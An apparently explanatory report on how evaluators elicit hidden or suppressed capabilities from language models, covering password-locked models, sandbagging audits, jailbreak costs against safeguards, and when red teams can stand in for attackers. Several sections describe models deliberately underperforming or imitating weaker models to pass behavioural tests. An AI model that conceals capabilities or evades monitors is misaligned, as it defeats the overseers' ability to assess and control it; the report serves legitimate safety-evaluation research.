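All of this evidence comes from one model with 8 billion parameters (individual weights), which is tiny by the standards of late 2026, and Che and colleagues acknowledge that other models may behave differently. But the suppression they studied is realistic, since a developer might well use unlearning before a release. Their finding that prompting can fail to reveal knowledge that fine-tuning recovers is a serious warning about any model whose developer relies on unlearning. The exact figures, such as 16 steps or 64 models out of 65, are much less likely to hold for a frontier model.

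### Models built to hide a capability

A test can also miss a capability because the model conceals it. Researchers have few natural examples of this to study, so Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built their own in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. Then they tried to recover the good answers without the password. Because they knew how well each model performed with the password, they could measure how much of that performance each attempt recovered.

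Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish prompts that reveal a capability from prompts that supply it. Asking a model to translate French like a professional reveals what it can do, but pasting a French dictionary into the prompt supplies the capability.

The main experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. A multiple-choice test of general knowledge needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer carries little information. Training on one subject usually unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password. But training on a subject that had never been locked did not work well. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model only on harmless tasks therefore cannot assume that a hidden dangerous capability will appear.

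The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the number. When they came from a weaker model, performance often stayed far below the level the password would have unlocked, no matter how many were used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The same problem would arise if a model's hidden skills exceeded those of any human expert.

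The team used reinforcement learning for tasks where someone can recognise a correct answer but nobody can demonstrate one. This often recovered most of the hidden performance, as long as the locked model already got some answers right. In mathematics, the locked model imitated a model so weak that there were few correct solutions to reward, and recovery was slow or failed. A customer who buys reinforcement fine-tuning and an evaluator with full white-box access would both face this limit.

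#### When was prompting enough?

Greenblatt and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can unlock hidden capabilities, but not that it is necessary, because they had made no special effort to help their models resist jailbreaks. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) reports that simple password-locked models are easy to unlock by prompting as well as by further training. In these cases an evaluator with black-box access could have found the capability.

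Researchers have since built stronger password locks. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), one model has a second layer of training, called circuit breaking, on top of the password lock. This makes the model's internal representations, as well as its answers, differ when the password is absent. To bring out some of the hidden capability without the password, the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reply and let the model continue, which partly recovered the capability. This technique requires no demonstrations or training, only an interface that lets the user start the reply.

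The locked models in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* go through one stage of training that makes them harder to unlock with prompts and another that makes them harder to unlock with fine-tuning. Because these stages are separate, fine-tuning may still unlock a model that skilled prompting can't. Both kinds of test are therefore worth running on a model that might be hiding capabilities.

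These experiments are also hard to interpret. If a lock is weak, breaking it reveals very little about the elicitation method. If locking destroyed the knowledge, failing to recover it is no evidence against the method.

#### How artificial are these models?

A password lock is a simple rule, while a model that hides a capability for its own reasons might do so in ways that depend on context. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained their models to be good at the tasks they then locked, which may have left the hidden skill more accessible than one acquired naturally. Both differences would make hidden capabilities easier to recover from the locked models than from models that hide them on their own.

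Researchers tested whether locks are harder to undo when models learn them from the start of training rather than afterwards. In toy models with 18 million parameters, locks learned from the start took two to four times as much data to undo, though the total was still small.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a contest in which one team tried to catch deliberately underperforming models, some of them based on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which is nearly ten times the size of Greenblatt's main models. Elicitation by training worked there too, but the researchers warn that it could be harder with a model that underperforms because of goals it developed itself than with one that has a password. The contest also had only ten models and one team of testers, too few to estimate how often such methods succeed. Together, the experiments give evaluators good reason to include fine-tuning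 when they suspect concealment, but do not establish how much fine-tuning would be enough.

### Gains without deeper access

Some of the largest recorded gains needed no special access. The best-known example is Project Naptime (Glazunov and Brand, 2024), which used the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. Meta, which created the benchmark, had found that language models did poorly at exploiting software flaws. But the benchmark gave a model a program's source code and asked for an input that would break it, with no room to reason first. Glazunov and Brand let models browse the code, run Python scripts and use a debugger over as many as 16 steps, and their system checked each answer automatically.

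In Meta's results, GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05 on buffer overflow vulnerabilities. With the new tools, it scored 0.71 in a single attempt and 1.00 with ten. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* describes this as a rise from 5% to 71% of vulnerabilities exploited, but the figures are average scores, because the benchmark gives partial credit. Extra attempts alone helped much less. With Meta's original prompt, the model reached only 0.20 with 20 attempts, and all its successes were partial.

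The tools did not help every model much. GPT-3.5 Turbo's single-attempt score rose only from 0.02 to 0.04, and smaller models generally had trouble using several tools in sequence. Clearer instructions sometimes raised scores substantially. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 over 20 attempts, and up to 0.72 after the researchers added one sentence telling it to exploit a vulnerability.

The gain also varied by task. For a second class of flaw, the researchers removed an unintended easy solution that many of the problems had. On the corrected problems, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 in one attempt with the tools and 0.26 with the original prompt. With 20 attempts, the gap widened to 0.55 against 0.32.

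#### Fine-tuning against better prompts

Later work has found similar effects. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning with methods that don't change the model's weights. They gave an open-weight coding model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, hacking puzzles from a competition for high-school students. It solved 58% of them with one attempt at each. They then tried to improve this score using eight hours of computing on one high-end chip, costing less than $36.

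They could spend this budget in five ways. Four left the weights unchanged: more attempts, more steps per attempt, letting the model rewrite its own prompt after a failure, and letting it redesign its sequence of steps. The fifth was to fine-tune the model on its own correct solutions. Rewriting the prompt helped most, improving on the baseline by more than 40%. Fine-tuning on just 33 successful solutions also helped, but longer training made the model's answers less varied, which reduced its chance of success over many attempts.

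On this budget, someone with the weights would have done better to work on the prompts than on fine-tuning. A larger budget might change that, because the fine-tuning here was very modest. The result also depends on being able to retry. An attacker can examine a copy of a program as often as they like, but a live login page may lock the account after a few failures. The attacker then has to improve the model beforehand, which makes fine-tuning relatively more valuable.

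#### Larger budgets on recent models

The UK AI Security Institute has measured the effect of giving models more computing time. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, on seven benchmarks. They let each model use far more tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes) than published tests usually allow. They also let it summarise its earlier work when it ran short of space, and submit answers repeatedly. Anyone with an API account and enough money can do the same.

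| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
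| HealthBench (clinical reasoning) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The averages hide large differences between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The cybersecurity results are more relevant to severe harm. On a set of 71 hacking puzzles, all ten models the institute tested were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token limit, so even that budget did not show how well they could do.

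Newer models usually made better use of a large budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early as the budget grew, while later ones generally kept improving. A test with a small fixed budget may therefore miss more capability with each generation of models, whatever access the evaluator has. An evaluator with the weights but a small budget could even get a lower score than an API user with a large budget.

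McFadyen and colleagues also varied whether a model was told that its answer was wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Hackers often get such feedback without extra effort, because an exploit either works or fails. Someone trying to grow a pathogen gets it slowly, from laboratory work, so the gains from repeated attempts in cybersecurity probably do not fully apply to biology.

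### Safeguards on frontier models

The step from 12 to 35 in the invented case raises the question of how much a frontier model's safeguards lower its measured performance. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark of cybersecurity requests that could serve attack or defence, partly answers this because it records refusals separately from failures. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 complied with only 37.6% of the requests that the benchmark classed as safe, but succeeded on 78.1% of those it complied with. A user would therefore have got a successful result for about 29% of the safe requests.

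Opus 5.5 would not necessarily succeed 78.1% of the time with its safeguards off, because the requests it refused may have been harder than the ones it accepted. Five of the models in the benchmark refused every request to build a proof of concept, a working demonstration that a flaw is real. Their scores come entirely from 430 requests for analysis, out of 587 safe requests in total, so they don't measure how well those models can build exploits.

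For closed-weight models, 5,586 of 5,614 refusals (99.5%) came from content filters and automatic switches to another model, rather than from the model itself. An evaluator who could turn these off would remove almost every recorded refusal without needing a helpful-only model. Some new refusals might then appear, because a filter that blocks a request immediately also prevents the model from refusing it. This was usual for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, where 863 of 865 refusals were immediate.

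Claude Opus 4.8, by contrast, had used an average of 246,873 tokens before a refusal ended the task, so it had often done a great deal of work by then. If the user could see that work as it progressed, a task counted as refused may still have given them substantial help.

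## When can an evaluator stand in for an attacker?

When skilled evaluators fail to get something dangerous out of a model, its developer may argue that attackers will fail too. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out this argument for cyberattacks. They begin with a specific risk, for example that with a model's help, a technical non-expert could find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. They choose hacking puzzles that stand in for this work, estimate what an apprentice would score, and check whether the model can bring a non-expert up to that level. If it can't, the developer argues that this risk is acceptable even without safeguards.

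The argument works only if the evaluators got at least as much out of the model as the attacker would. Goemans and colleagues therefore match the amount of elicitation to the attacker's sophistication. For a sophisticated attacker, they want evaluators to keep revising prompts, tools and fine-tuning until the model no longer fails for trivial reasons and further work brings little improvement.

### The bounding adversary

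*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post by Josh Clymer for the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, gives the fullest account of this substitution. Clymer defines "human-bounding elicitation" as work that estimates the most a human adversary could achieve by modifying a model or interacting with it. The developer replaces the attackers with a red team that is at least as dangerous, which Clymer calls a "bounding adversary". If the red team cannot reach a dangerous level of performance, the attackers should not be able to either.

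Clymer gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors, which probably has more people than the combined pool of lone-wolf terrorists who might misuse the model. Each contractor is probably also more skilled. Whether the team is good enough then depends on how its labour and skills compare with the attackers'.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes such a team in more detail. Its test relies on the same substitution, though it measures how long people take to get past a model's safeguards rather than the model's capabilities. The attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The red team has at least as much access to the model and information about its safeguards as the attacker. It can also use whatever else a novice could, including other AI models and jailbreaks sold on black markets.

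The red team also has to want to succeed. Clymer and colleagues propose paying contractors a bonus for getting past the safeguards and dropping those who perform much worse than the rest. Nobody on the team should own shares in the developer, because a shareholder, unlike an attacker, gains if the test finds nothing and the product goes on sale.

### The condition

Let S(access, skill, effort) be the best success rate that someone can reach on a set of tasks. Effort includes money and computing power as well as time. An evaluator's best result is at least as high as an attacker's if the evaluator can do everything the attacker can do with the model, and has at least equal skill and effort:

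S(evaluator's access, skill, effort) ≥ S(attacker's access, skill, effort)

This holds because S cannot fall when access, skill or time increases. A person can leave any surplus unused.

The evaluator reports a measured score, though, and S is the best score they could have reached. If they spent their time badly, the measured score falls short of S by some unknown amount:

attacker's best result ≤ evaluator's measured score + evaluator's shortfall

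In the invented case, fine-tuning raised the score to 61 tasks out of 100. If the model becomes dangerous at 80, the evaluator can underestimate attackers' score by up to 18 tasks and still be right that they will not reach the danger level. If the threshold is 65, that margin is only 3 tasks. Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds so that someone else's better elicitation does not immediately produce a dangerous capability.

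Evaluators' and attackers' access can be hard to compare because each may be able to do something the other cannot. An evaluator who can only send prompts to a helpful-only model faces no refusals but cannot fine-tune. A fine-tuning customer can retrain the model but still has to deal with filters. Neither can do everything the other can, so neither can stand in for the other. An evaluator who tests a model before release may also lack jailbreaks that users publish later, even with access to the weights.

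An attacker's skill depends partly on having the right data. Goemans and colleagues point out that a state may own a private database of software vulnerabilities, which would provide better training examples than anything an evaluator has. Evaluators also have to decide which attacker's skill to match. Clymer and colleagues require red-team members to be more competent than novices on average, but a comparison based on averages can miss one unusually able attacker.

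Evaluators can at least state their assumptions in advance. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), which deals with open-weight models, suggests registering before testing begins which elicitation methods correspond to which attacker. A basic-level test might use only jailbreak prompts, while an expert-level test could add fine-tuning, systematic prompt optimisation and extra software around the model. The paper also warns that tests with one person in one session may understate what an organised group can do.

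### More access, lower score

The idea that deeper access can only help comes from older work on computer security and image recognition. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing whether models withstand inputs designed to fool them, explains that robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box attackers, but not the reverse. Someone with the weights can run every black-box method by sending inputs, reading outputs and ignoring the rest. The same reasoning applies to capability, as long as the person has enough hardware. A thief with one server can make fewer attempts than a customer who uses the provider's data centre, which is a difference in effort rather than access.

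Black-box attacks sometimes score higher than white-box attacks, even though white-box attackers have more access. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) treats this as a sign that something is wrong with the white-box attack. The paper examined nine image-classifier defences that were claimed to resist white-box attacks. Seven of them made gradients useless to the attacker without removing the underlying weakness. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially, under each original paper's assumptions about the attacker. The defences' creators had full access to their own systems, so their mistake came entirely from failing to use that access well enough.

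Capability evaluators can easily check their white-box methods by running their best black-box methods alongside them. If prompting alone beats fine-tuning, the fine-tuning was probably poor, and the evaluators should report the higher score and keep working.

Lack of time is a common cause of poor white-box results. According to Casper and colleagues, fine-tuning usually depends on code and settings that developers configure precisely over weeks or months of testing. Outside evaluators can save much of that time if they are allowed to use the developer's code. Casper and colleagues also report that some of the most effective attacks on language models come from people writing prompts, with or without help from software. An evaluator who spends a short visit getting the fine-tuning code to run could therefore end up with a lower score than one who spends the same days on prompts.

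### One week against one year

Suppose five evaluators have white-box access to a new model for one week, with all safeguards off, and work a total of 200 hours. After release, members of the public spend 100,000 hours over a year trying to get more out of the model through ordinary accounts. The evaluators have more access but less time than the public, so the condition does not hold and either group could do better.

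The result depends on which methods raise the model's score the most. In one version of the case, fine-tuning raises the score to 61 and no black-box method raises it above 50. If the evaluators get fine-tuning to work, their score of 61 is a valid upper bound on what the public will achieve. If their code is still failing on Friday, they report the helpful-only model's score of 35, which the public eventually exceeds.

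Now suppose that some combination of prompts and tools would solve 70 tasks, and that the safeguards do not stop it. In each hour of searching, an evaluator has a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding it, and an average member of the public has a 1 in 20,000 chance. Even if the evaluators spend their whole week searching, they have only about a 10% chance of finding it. Members of the public would find it about five times on average, and the chance that none of them does is less than 1%. In this case the evaluators' result of 61 tasks is too low, even though they had the weights and their fine-tuning worked.

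Attackers can use what the public publishes, even though most people do not want to harm anyone. Clymer and colleagues expect safeguards to weaken after launch partly for this reason, since harmless users may find and share jailbreaks that a novice could never have invented. Evaluators therefore have to count the work an attacker can borrow from others as well as the attacker's own. Redwood Research accepts that 100 contractors cannot outdo the whole open-model community. But the contractors can read what that community publishes, so they can stay ahead of a lone attacker who reads the same things. This works only if the developer keeps employing them after the model's release.

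Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives the red team extra advantages, including greater access, because a bad actor might put in much more work. This is sensible, but the paper doesn't specify how much extra access makes up for a given number of hours. A developer that uses this approach needs evidence that the extra access helped the red team at least as much as the missing time would have.

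### Losing the advantage

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, make this kind of advantage central to their case for when evaluations can be trusted. They argue that a developer might be able to justify claiming that its evaluators will outperform people who want to misuse the model, but that doing so may require giving evaluators privileges the public lacks, such as fine-tuning.

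Evaluators keep this advantage only while the weights are secure. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, the same two researchers say that if the weights leak or the developer publishes them, attackers will be on "essentially the same footing" as the evaluators. Any lead the evaluators still have must then come from skill and effort.

Suppose that, in the worked case, a thief as skilled as the five evaluators steals the weights and has a year to use them. The thief has equal access, equal skill and more time, so the condition is reversed, and the evaluators' score becomes a lower bound on what the thief could achieve. If a developer uses special access to compensate for a short evaluation, its evidence about misuse risk therefore depends partly on its security, and it should say so. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require developers to publish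 and justify assumptions like this one, with review by outside experts.

Much of what a state can do is secret, so evaluators who hope to outperform a state attacker may not know how skilled they need to be.

### Can a test set an upper bound at all?

*Declare and Justify* allows that a bound on misuse may be possible, but *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* states flatly that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capabilities. Its main reason is that nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation was as good as possible. More training, better tools or a new way of interacting with the model might let it succeed at a task it had failed, as happened when Project Naptime gave models tools for finding software flaws. A model that has some of the skills for a dangerous task might also learn the rest from material in its prompt.

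Clymer's Redwood Research post defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on how a particular model will score in a particular deployment. The bound covers the best performance that certain people will get while the model and its environment stay the same, which the post calls a "stationary" deployment. Barnett and Thiergart's claim is about the best performance that anyone could ever get from the model by any method, so the two claims don't conflict, though they appear to. Barnett and Thiergart largely accept this distinction, since they say that evaluators concerned with misuse need to consider only what humans can elicit.

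A larger disagreement is about practice. Clymer thinks comparing a red team with its human opponents is relatively straightforward once the deployment is fixed. Barnett and Thiergart think it "extremely likely" that current evaluations miss important threats or fail to bring out what a model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports their caution, noting that a red team's failure to find risks does not mean the risks are low, particularly if the team had limited access or resources.

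Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a paper from a security company's research laboratory, considers a test in which 520 independent prompts produce no harmful outputs. The tester can then be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful outputs is below 0.57%. But this bound applies only to prompts drawn in the same way, and an attacker deliberately chooses prompts unlike the ones that fail.

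A red team that adapts its prompts searches more but produces fewer independent trials. If an expert tries 100 prompts and bases each on the response to the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. The strength of the evidence from a failed campaign depends on how often the same procedure succeeds on models that have the capability and how often it wrongly flags acceptable ones. Suppose it succeeds on 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with a dangerous one, so it divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. If the procedure wrongly flags 85% of acceptable models, a failure divides those odds by only 1.5.

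Evaluators can estimate the 90% figure by running their procedure on a positive control, Kaur's term for a model known to have the capability. The password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues could serve as positive controls. Kaur finds that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish how often their methods succeed on them. Without that number, readers cannot tell how much it should reassure them when a test doesn't find the capability.

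Kaur's analysis also supports the broader claim about upper bounds. When successes are rare, a failed test is almost no evidence that every elicitation method would fail, however many prompts the test includes. Clymer's narrower claim still holds as a judgement of probability about specified attackers over a specified period.

### When methods improve

In real deployments, S can only rise as people discover new prompts, tools and training methods, because the old ones remain available.

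While the weights are secure, a developer can deal with new jailbreaks by repeating the evaluation. Clymer and colleagues simulate what happens when someone publishes a universal jailbreak, one that works for any request. In their example, risk takes three months to exceed the developer's limit because a novice needs a long time to carry out an attack. A developer that notices the problem and can restrict access within one month therefore has time to act. The numbers are illustrative, and the approach fails for attacks that take only a few days.

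After a developer releases a model's weights, evaluators can repeat the test and may find that the model has become dangerous, but nobody can recall the copies. Goemans and colleagues conclude that the safety argument for an open model needs more foresight. Redwood Research doubts that a developer can find a bounding adversary for "the entirety of the ML research community", and suggests forecasting improvements as well as monitoring them.

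If an evaluation includes a forecast, the evaluator has to consider whether the model will become dangerous as methods improve, as well as whether it is dangerous now. Suppose the fine-tuned model solves 61 tasks today, becomes dangerous at 80, and gains eight tasks a year from better methods. It would become dangerous in less than two and a half years without any change to its weights. The rate of improvement is very uncertain, but evaluators can give forecasters more data. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting capability at many levels of computing power instead of one. The resulting curve indicates how much an attacker might gain as computing gets cheaper, though it can't be used to predict new techniques.

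### When the model is the adversary

A model that pursues its own aims might use abilities that no one has managed to elicit. Matched access gives no bound on what such a model could do, because the model is not limited to what someone could elicit through an API account or even with the weights. Barnett and Thiergart say that evaluators would have to get close to the model's "true limit", and they see no current way for evaluators to justify a claim to have done so. For instance, a model might be able to exploit a kind of software vulnerability that humans have never noticed, so evaluators would have no examples of the technique to fine-tune it on.

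Redwood Research describes a separate problem, "generalization-bounding elicitation", which is to find out how dangerously a model might perform if something in its deployment unlocks behaviour it did not show in testing. Evaluators prompt or train another version of the model to perform at least as dangerously as the original might, and use that version as a stand-in for the original.

An evaluator can stand in for an attacker by prompting a helpful-only model, if helpful-only training has already removed whatever was holding the model back. A general reluctance to do harm would probably show up during that training, so the developer could train it away. But a model that deliberately underperforms on only a few important tasks might keep doing so. Clymer thought that models at the time could barely do the reasoning this requires, but that is weak reassurance about the models of late 2026.

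Evaluators can instead fine-tune the model on the dangerous tasks. Suppose they have ten such tasks, train on five and test on the other five. If the model deliberately underperforms only on a task about secretly colluding with other models, and that task is in the test set, the training may not correct the underperformance. Human demonstrations can also teach a model to work in ways that do not suit it. On RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants did, so an agent that copied the humans might do worse.

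Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, gives a mathematical reason why a behavioural test can show that a model distinguishes two inputs but, without the model's cooperation, can never show that it is unable to. The argument describes the model and the evaluator by which inputs each can tell apart. If the evaluator can tell two inputs apart and the model cannot, the model must give the same answer to both, so a thorough test will expose it. If the model can make every distinction the evaluator can, and more, it can answer as though it could not make the extra ones. It can therefore pass for a weaker model, and if the imitation is exact, no test of its behaviour will reveal the difference.

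The proof assumes that the model can work out how the evaluator perceives things and produce the right imitation, which may be very hard in practice. It also assumes that the model's weights stay the same, since Mahran's definitions treat a fine-tuned model as a different model. Mahran discusses published evidence that adding random noise to a model's weights can expose deliberate underperformance. Evaluators who suspect concealment therefore have a reason to seek white-box access even if every human attacker will have only an API account.

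## Do results from deep access overstate the risk of a deployed model?

Suppose a company offers a closed model only through an API, with every safeguard on, and does not sell fine-tuning. Evaluators switch off the safeguards, fine-tune the model and report that it solves 61 of the 100 laboratory tasks in the invented case. The company could object that this score exaggerates the risk from its product. Its argument would have four premises:

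1. The risk from a deployed model depends on what its actual users can get it to do.
2. API users cannot change the weights or switch off the safeguards.
3. The safeguards hold well enough against people who try to get past them.
4. The weights stay secure.

If all four are true, hardly anyone can get the performance that the evaluators measured, and the score overstates the risk.

Some evaluators accept parts of this argument. Bowen and colleagues think that a model with dangerous capabilities may be safe to offer through an API if it consistently refuses dangerous requests. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the UK AI Security Institute stressed that the results of its 2026 cybersecurity tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 do not necessarily reflect what the public can get from the model.

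### What users can reach

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue for testing a system in the form its users encounter. They write about audits in general, with a New York City law on hiring software as their main example, and do not discuss attackers. They point out that the same training data or procedure can produce models that behave quite differently, so an auditor who studies only the data or the procedure cannot be sure how the finished model will behave. An auditor who sends inputs to the finished model avoids this problem, and Cen and Alur consider the results "faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice".

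A company could extend this reasoning to fine-tuning, since the evaluators' fine-tuned model is not the one it sells. Black-box tests also work unchanged on models with different designs, need less technical skill and cost less to repeat, which is useful when a company changes its safeguards every few weeks.

But whether faithful answers are enough depends on what the auditor wants to know. Cen and Alur describe a requirement as a function g, and a system f complies if g(f) ≤ 0. For the hiring law, g compares the rates at which the software selects people from different groups, and an auditor can estimate those rates from a sample of applicants. A limit on worst-case harm has a different form:

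g(f) = (greatest harm from f's answer to any input in S) − η

Here S is the set of inputs that matter and η is the most harm the rule allows. An auditor who tries 1,000 inputs gets faithful answers to them, but an untried input may produce the most harmful answer. Cen and Alur call black-box access a minimum that is not always sufficient.

The premise that risk depends on actual users has the same difficulty, because users differ. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse the product and ten of them get past its safeguards. The average score rises only from 12 to 12.2, but ten people now have a model that solves 35 tasks. One of them might be enough to cause severe harm. The company can fairly reply that the premise holds if "actual users" includes the most successful ones, and that performance that even they cannot elicit adds nothing to the risk. But then it cannot defend its product by describing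 a typical customer.

### Getting the same result without the weights

API users of the company in the example cannot change the weights or switch off safeguards, but many real companies make exceptions. Some sell fine-tuning, and some relax safeguards for customers they trust. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 went on general release with strong safeguards, while a small number of partners received Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity. Testing the model with some safeguards off is therefore a fairly direct test of what those partners have.

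A more general objection is that users do not need to change a model if they can get the same result with a jailbreak or better tools. Evaluators' fine-tuning may also approximate the effect of jailbreaks that nobody has found yet, since it did at least as well as most of the other attacks that Che and colleagues tried.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a comparison that supports this objection. OpenAI took the best universal jailbreak from its automated searches and ran it with blocking turned off. The jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 83.6% for the same model without the jailbreak. The jailbreak therefore barely reduced the model's capability, and only the blocking prevented an attacker from using it.

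In the invented case, this kind of evidence suggests that a user with a good jailbreak could achieve the rise from 12 to 35. It is much weaker evidence that a user could achieve the rise from 35 to 61, which came from fine-tuning. The company can reasonably ask the evaluators why they think some combination of prompts and tools would get a customer to 61.

### How well do deployed safeguards hold?

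The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that the institute's testers had found universal jailbreaks for every system they had tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems provided prohibited information about as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would have. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defines as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

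Two other sources give narrower figures. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the institute's work on a new OpenAI chatbot. Hall's *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (2026) reports how many jailbreaks already known to 0DIN, a bug-bounty company, still worked on new Claude models.

| System and domain | Source | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
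| A leading system, biological misuse | UK AI Security Institute | 10 minutes of expert time | Universal jailbreak |
| Another, released six months later, biological misuse | UK AI Security Institute | More than 7 hours of expert time | Universal jailbreak |
| OpenAI's newest chatbot in May 2026, hacking | The Star | About 6 hours | Prohibited hacking tips |
| GPT-5.6, cybersecurity | OpenAI | Often a matter of hours | Universal jailbreaks in every round of the institute's tests |
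| Grok 4.5, all domains tested | *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* | $58 ($24 for cyber alone) | Universal jailbreak |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* | Under $300 | Universal jailbreak |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* | Over $14,000 (estimate) | None found |
| Claude Fable 5 at launch | Hall | Known jailbreaks only | 11 worked, against 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7 |

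The institute kept finding universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 while FAR.AI found none, but the two tests gave the attacker very different advantages. OpenAI let the institute's experts read the reasoning of the model that screens conversations, the exact wording of its policies and the labels its classifiers gave to each attempt. Real attackers see none of this, so they would probably need longer than the experts did. FAR.AI assumed an attacker who makes little effort, and it notes that for some models real expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten. OpenAI had also worked to fix the jailbreaks that the institute reported before launch, although the institute expected to find similar ones.

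The dispute over whether testers should have matched access or the deepest access also applies to safeguard tests. A tester who can see how the filters respond may overstate how easily an outsider who can't see this could defeat them, while an automated search that simulates a novice may understate it.

A company can reply that its safeguards do not have to stop every request, because serious harm takes many steps. OpenAI expects useful help with a cyberattack to take dozens or hundreds of turns, and it can suspend or ban an account that keeps setting off its monitors. On a deliberately difficult test set, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity material and 94.8% of high-risk biology material. If three cyber requests each had an independent 19.4% chance of getting past the monitoring system, all three would get through less than 1% of the time.

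This calculation is weak because it treats the requests as independent. A universal jailbreak that gets the first request through will probably work on the next one. Some of the jailbreaks the institute found in GPT-5.6 worked throughout long tasks, including finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits. The number of steps offers much less protection against an attacker who has one of these jailbreaks.

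Safeguards are nonetheless improving. The jailbreak that OpenAI tested on CyberGym succeeded on 10.0% of tasks against the initial safeguards and on none after further work on them. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks before it released GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports that its newer GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

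But progress has been uneven. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the UK institute's red team, reports that the same model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The institute also found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its robustness to attack, with capability accounting for less than 10% of the variation in robustness. A capable model with strong biology filters may therefore still have weak cybersecurity filters.

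Less public evidence supports the premise that the weights stay secure. OpenAI describes encrypting saved versions of its models and isolating its systems more strictly, but such measures cannot guarantee that every attempted theft will fail. A company that relies on this premise is predicting that its security will hold for as long as the model remains worth stealing.

### Does fine-tuning reveal a capability or teach one?

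The company might also argue that the evaluators created the capability they claim to have found. If fine-tuning taught the model to do the extra 26 tasks, the score of 61 reflects both the model and the evaluators' training data. A customer without that data could not get the same result from the API by writing better prompts.

To judge whether training revealed an ability or taught a new one, evaluators can first look at how much training it took. In Che and colleagues' experiments, a few training steps undid unlearning, which suggests that the model still had the ability. If a change needs 100,000 expert examples and weeks of computing, the model probably learned something new. The amount of training is only a rough guide, because a capable model can learn a fact from one example, and a well-hidden ability might take a lot of training to recover.

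A second clue is whether fine-tuning on one group of tasks improves the model's performance on others whose answers do not appear in the training data. If examples about one laboratory technique improve the model's advice on an unrelated technique, they probably taught it to answer in a useful form or to stop withholding information, since they cannot have supplied the specific knowledge it is using.

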